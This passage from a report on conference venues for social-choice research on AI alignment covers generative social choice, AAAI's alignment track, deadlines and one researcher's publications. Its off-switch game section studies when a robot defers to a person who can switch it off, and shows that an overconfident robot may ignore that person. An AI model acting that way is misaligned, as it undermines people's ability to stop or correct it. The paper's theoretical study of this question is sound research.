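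To prove that this works, suppose it fails, so that 20 people would all rate some statement *s* at least 5 but each receives a statement they rate below 5. Consider the round in which the method set aside the first of these people. All 20 were still available, so the 20th-highest rating of *s* was at least 5, and the statement the method chose must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone who received that statement therefore rates it at least 5, including the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

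In the first round, the model has to process all 100 people's answers at once. A larger population's answers might not fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no method can guarantee the axiom if the model can write statements only for groups of 16 or fewer, however many requests the method makes. They also prove that even if the model can handle an eighth of the population, the number of requests needed can grow exponentially with the population.

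These impossibility proofs rely on contrived populations, in which any small group has some statement that its members like and nobody else does. Real opinions probably have more structure. If so, the method can write its statements for a random sample, whose size is at most proportional to

$$k^4\left(d + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of statements, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how complex the opinions are. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so in principle the method could serve a whole country.

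Fish and colleagues give the example of opinions that vary along three dimensions, such as social, fiscal and religious views, for which *d* is 4. With five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This wouldn't help with a survey of 100 people, and 12,000 answers of hundreds of tokens each wouldn't have fitted into the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o could process. The theorem shows that the sample need not grow with the population, but not whether a practical sample would be enough.

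For the tests, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion policy in writing and rate five statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did nearly as well when both ratings were of the same statement, so its accuracy didn't come only from differences in how popular the statements were.

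Writing statements for the method was harder. GPT-4o could write a good statement for a given group but was poor at identifying which people might agree with one another, so Fish and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm for that part. In the theory, the whole task is a single request to the model, so only an experiment could have revealed this weakness.

They then showed the resulting five statements to a new sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one chose a level below "well", the midpoint. The survey is good evidence that people felt represented, but it couldn't confirm that the axiom held, because nobody can search every possible statement for one that 20 people would all have rated higher.

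These results come from a later version of the paper. According to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), the five statements in the 2024 version were about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. OpenAI had already experimented with asking the public about this, so the paper had a direct link to alignment.

### Why EC suited the paper

Balanced justified representation builds on justified representation, an older axiom from research on electing committees. EC's reviewers are much more likely than those at a machine learning conference to know that research. The 2026 programme, for example, has several papers on committee elections, including an axiomatic analysis of proportionality. Reviewers who already know the older axiom can more quickly see what is new in the balanced version.

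Length may also have mattered. Fish and colleagues' paper occupies a single page of the EC proceedings (p. 985), so they evidently chose the option of publishing only an abstract. The full paper came out in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026 and is 52 pages long, according to Procaccia's *Working Papers* page. A nine-page version would have had to leave most of the proofs or most of the tests to the appendix.

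Still, a machine learning conference might have taken the first paper. ICML accepted the sequel and chose it for a talk. In the sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the theory to statements of varying length and used GPT-4o to summarise opinions about city improvements and reviews of drugs. Two of the three had worked on the first paper. Both papers combine theorems with tests, so a change in the type of paper can't explain the change of venue.

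### AAAI's track on alignment

AAAI announced a special track on alignment for its 2025 conference and has kept it since. The first volume of papers, which AAAI (2025) published that April, has 586 pages. The second, from AAAI (2026), has 106 papers on about 980 pages. If the papers in the first volume were about as long, there were roughly 64, so the track grew by about two thirds in a year. It is still far smaller than the main track, for which AAAI reported nearly 29,000 submissions in 2026. The proceedings don't list the number of submissions to the alignment track, so its acceptance rate is unknown.

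None of the 106 titles in the second volume mentions social choice, voting or axioms. These five come closest to the subject:

| Paper in the AAAI-26 alignment track | Subject, going by the title |
|---|---|
| *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues) | A theory of long-term alignment when people repeatedly select a model's outputs |
| *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi) | How hard it is for people and AI systems to reach agreement |
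| *Moral Change Or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues) | Feedback from people whose moral judgements change over time |
| *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz) | RLHF for people with diverse preferences |
| *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan) | How quickly RLHF learns from a fixed set of comparisons |

Only the first two look like game theory, though a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains. Conitzer is an author of *Moral Change Or Noise?*, so at least one leading social choice theorist has used the track. Most of the volume covers other topics, such as attacks on language models, safety training and benchmarks. A theorist's paper in this track could easily have had reviewers who knew alignment well but had never worked with voting rules.

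For the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) listed eight topics, including value alignment, the oversight of capable systems, interpretability and public participation. The criteria for reviewers were relevance to alignment, engagement with the existing literature, novelty and quality of evaluation. The last could be a problem for theorists, because reviewers are asked whether a method is "evaluated sufficiently to prove its utility". A theorem can show that a voting rule satisfies an axiom, but a reviewer may not accept this as proof that the rule is useful.

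The call for the 2027 conference has ten topics. AAAI (2026) replaced superintelligence with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, and added human–AI interaction and the alignment of many systems acting together. It also widened the participation topic to include "pluralistic alignment", with a question about how AI systems should behave when people's values conflict, which social choice theorists study. But the 22 keywords available to authors still don't include social choice, game theory or mechanism design.

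AAAI also added a fifth criterion for papers that contribute a measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on, and there is no equivalent for theorems. AAAI doesn't say a paper must do well on every criterion, but an experimental paper now has one more way to earn credit than a purely theoretical one.

AAAI's main track looks friendlier to theory than its alignment track. In the general call for the 2027 conference, AAAI says that contributions may be theoretical, that claims may have "theoretical and/or empirical soundness", and that detailed proofs are one way to make results reproducible. A theorist with an axiomatic paper on RLHF might therefore do better in the main track. The case for this is somewhat weaker because AAAI also says in the same call that the alignment track welcomes work on economic incentives and conflicting values, and that reviewers there will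 emphasise technical correctness.

The alignment track has a practical advantage, though, because its authors can probably all respond to their reviewers. In AAAI's main track, as at EC, authors get no chance to respond if their paper is rejected in the first phase of review. The alignment track's timetable included first-phase rejections for 2026 but shows none for 2027. AAAI won't move a paper from one track to the other. But the alignment track's deadline was 24 days after the main track's, so authors could withdraw a paper from the main track and submit it to the alignment track.

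Every paper in AAAI's main track also gets an AI-written review. If today's systems undervalue theory as GPT-4o mini did when it ranked ICLR papers, these reviews could hurt theorists. AAAI has limited the risk by leaving ratings and recommendations out of the AI reviews and by showing these reviews to human reviewers only after they submit their own.

### The axioms paper at AAAI

A one-page summary of the main results from Ge and colleagues' NeurIPS paper appeared at AAAI in 2025 under the same title. The summary is by Evi Micha, one of the paper's seven authors, and contains no new theorems, so it should not count as a second acceptance.

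Micha's summary was most likely part of AAAI's New Faculty Highlights programme, which would suit a one-page summary by a single author, although the proceedings entry doesn't name the programme. The summary is in issue 27 of that year's proceedings and the alignment track's papers are in issue 26, so it wasn't part of that track either.

Ge and colleagues had stressed that their results were theoretical, but Micha was bolder about practice, writing that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. Such a claim fits naturally in a summary for a general AI audience.

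### IJCAI and the off-switch game

IJCAI published *The Off-Switch Game*, one of the best-known game-theoretic papers on alignment, in 2017. In it, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who had also written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth *u* to the person, but it doesn't know *u*. It can act straight away, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. A rational person who knows *u* will allow the action only if *u* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth at least as much to the robot as the better of its other two options:

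$$E[\max(u, 0)] \geq \max(E[u], 0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting straight away is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will prevent the bad outcome. A robot that was certain of *u* would gain nothing by waiting.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they are wrong with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p*, so the robot should wait only if *p* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only if *p* is below 5%. An overconfident robot may therefore ignore a person who is nearly always right.

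The inequality takes one line to prove, so the paper's value lies mostly in the model. IJCAI's reviewers could have said the result was too easy, as two NIPS reviewers had said of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

IJCAI's 2024 programme included the talks "Democratic Foundations of Fair AI via Social Choice" and "Normative Infrastructure for AI Alignment", and the Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms met there in 2025. AAAI's alignment track, which Hadfield-Menell helped to chair for 2026 and 2027, now competes with IJCAI.

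### Dates, readers and jobs

A theorist's choice often depends on the calendar, because no conference here accepts a paper that is under review at another.

| | EC 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | AAAI-27 main track | AAAI-27 alignment track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper due | 9 February | 6 May | 28 July | 21 August |
| Early rejections | 26 March | None | 24 September | None listed |
| Final decisions | 18 May | 24 September | 30 November | 30 November |
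| Main text | 18 pages | 9 pages | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Experiments | Not among the criteria | Not required for the Theory type | Not required | Favoured by the fifth criterion |

After EC's first-round rejections in 2026, authors had nearly six weeks to prepare a version for NeurIPS. Second-round rejections came 12 days after the NeurIPS deadline, so those papers had to wait for AAAI in the summer. NeurIPS announces its decisions too late for rejected papers to be submitted to AAAI. An AAAI rejection on 30 November leaves about ten weeks before EC's next deadline, if that deadline is in early February as it was in 2025 and 2026.

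Moving a paper from EC to NeurIPS or AAAI also takes more work than one would expect from the dates, because authors have to cut the text by half or more and explain the voting theory to readers who have never studied it.

Many economists read EC papers but rarely appear at the machine learning conferences. Two of them, Annie Liang and Drew Fudenberg, wrote the 2026 EC paper on delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, and Liang gave a plenary talk at the same conference on what economists can learn about AI from economic theory. These readers can tell a theorist whether the incentives in a model make sense, but they are less likely to be able to change how a company trains its AI.

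It is harder to establish how much each conference counts in hiring. EC's option to publish only an abstract in the proceedings suggests that economics departments and business schools still care mainly about journals, since authors would otherwise have little reason to use it. Computer science departments do value EC. Northwestern publicised 17 papers there in 2026 by people from three of its schools. For a job at an AI company, a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR probably counts for more, because the people hiring publish there themselves. Machine learning researchers also seem to see EC as part of another field, since ICLR leaves it off the list of venues that qualify someone to review.

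### Where theorists send their alignment papers

Several theorists who publish at EC have sent their work on alignment elsewhere. Hollender and Kraiczy each had a paper at EC in 2026, one on cake-cutting and the other on committee elections, but their joint paper on RLHF went to ICLR. Halpern, Micha and Procaccia, three of the seven people who wrote the axioms paper, were also on EC's 2026 programme. These theorists know the conference well, so they can't have overlooked it.

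A count of one author's papers gives a rough idea of the pattern. Procaccia is a useful case, having published at both EC and the machine learning conferences for years. ML Anthology's *Procaccia, Ariel D* page, an index of papers in machine learning and AI, can be combined with EC's proceedings. Together they show at least five conference papers from 2023 to 2026 with "alignment" or "generative social choice" in the title:

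| Paper | Conference | Type |
|---|---|---|
| *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* | NeurIPS 2024 | Theory only |
| *Generative Social Choice* | EC 2024 | Theory with experiments |
| *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* | ICML 2025 | Not classified |
| *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* | ICML 2025 | Theory with experiments |
| *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | NeurIPS 2025 | Not classified |

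The index lists only titles and authors, which isn't enough to classify the other two papers. Four of the five went to machine learning conferences and none to AAAI or IJCAI. Micha's summary isn't counted because Procaccia isn't an author.

Theorists don't consistently send pure theory to EC and papers with experiments to machine learning conferences. Of the three papers whose type is known, the one without experiments went to NeurIPS, and the one at EC used a language model to summarize the US public's views on chatbots. Among other authors, Hollender and Kraiczy published a paper at ICLR with theorems but no experiments. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026), published at AAMAS, combines ideas from voting theory with experiments. Its method searches for a consensus statement that even the least satisfied person can accept,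 and it did better on this measure than the Habermas Machine. Blair also had a paper at EC in 2026, and Larson co-wrote *The Alignment Game*, published at AAAI.

A paper's subject seems to explain the choice of conference better than its method does. Papers about training models from human comparisons have mostly gone to the conferences that model developers follow, whether or not the papers include experiments. *Generative Social Choice* is closer to traditional voting theory because it is about representing a population and uses a language model only as a tool.

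The count covers only one computer scientist with long experience of NeurIPS, and an economist's list would probably look different. Searching by title also leaves out related work, such as *Policy Aggregation* and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Including the second, which was at EC in 2026, would raise EC's share from one in five to two in six.

A list of venues also omits the venues that rejected a paper earlier. *Generative Social Choice* was available as a preprint by September 2023 and appeared at EC the following July, but these dates aren't enough to tell whether EC was the authors' first choice. Authors rarely explain in their papers why they chose a venue. They may have followed a co-author's preference, accommodated a student who needed a publication before applying for jobs, or taken the next deadline.

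Theorists can also reach EC's community without submitting to the conference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and three colleagues, is forthcoming in *SIGecom Exchanges*, published by the group that runs EC.
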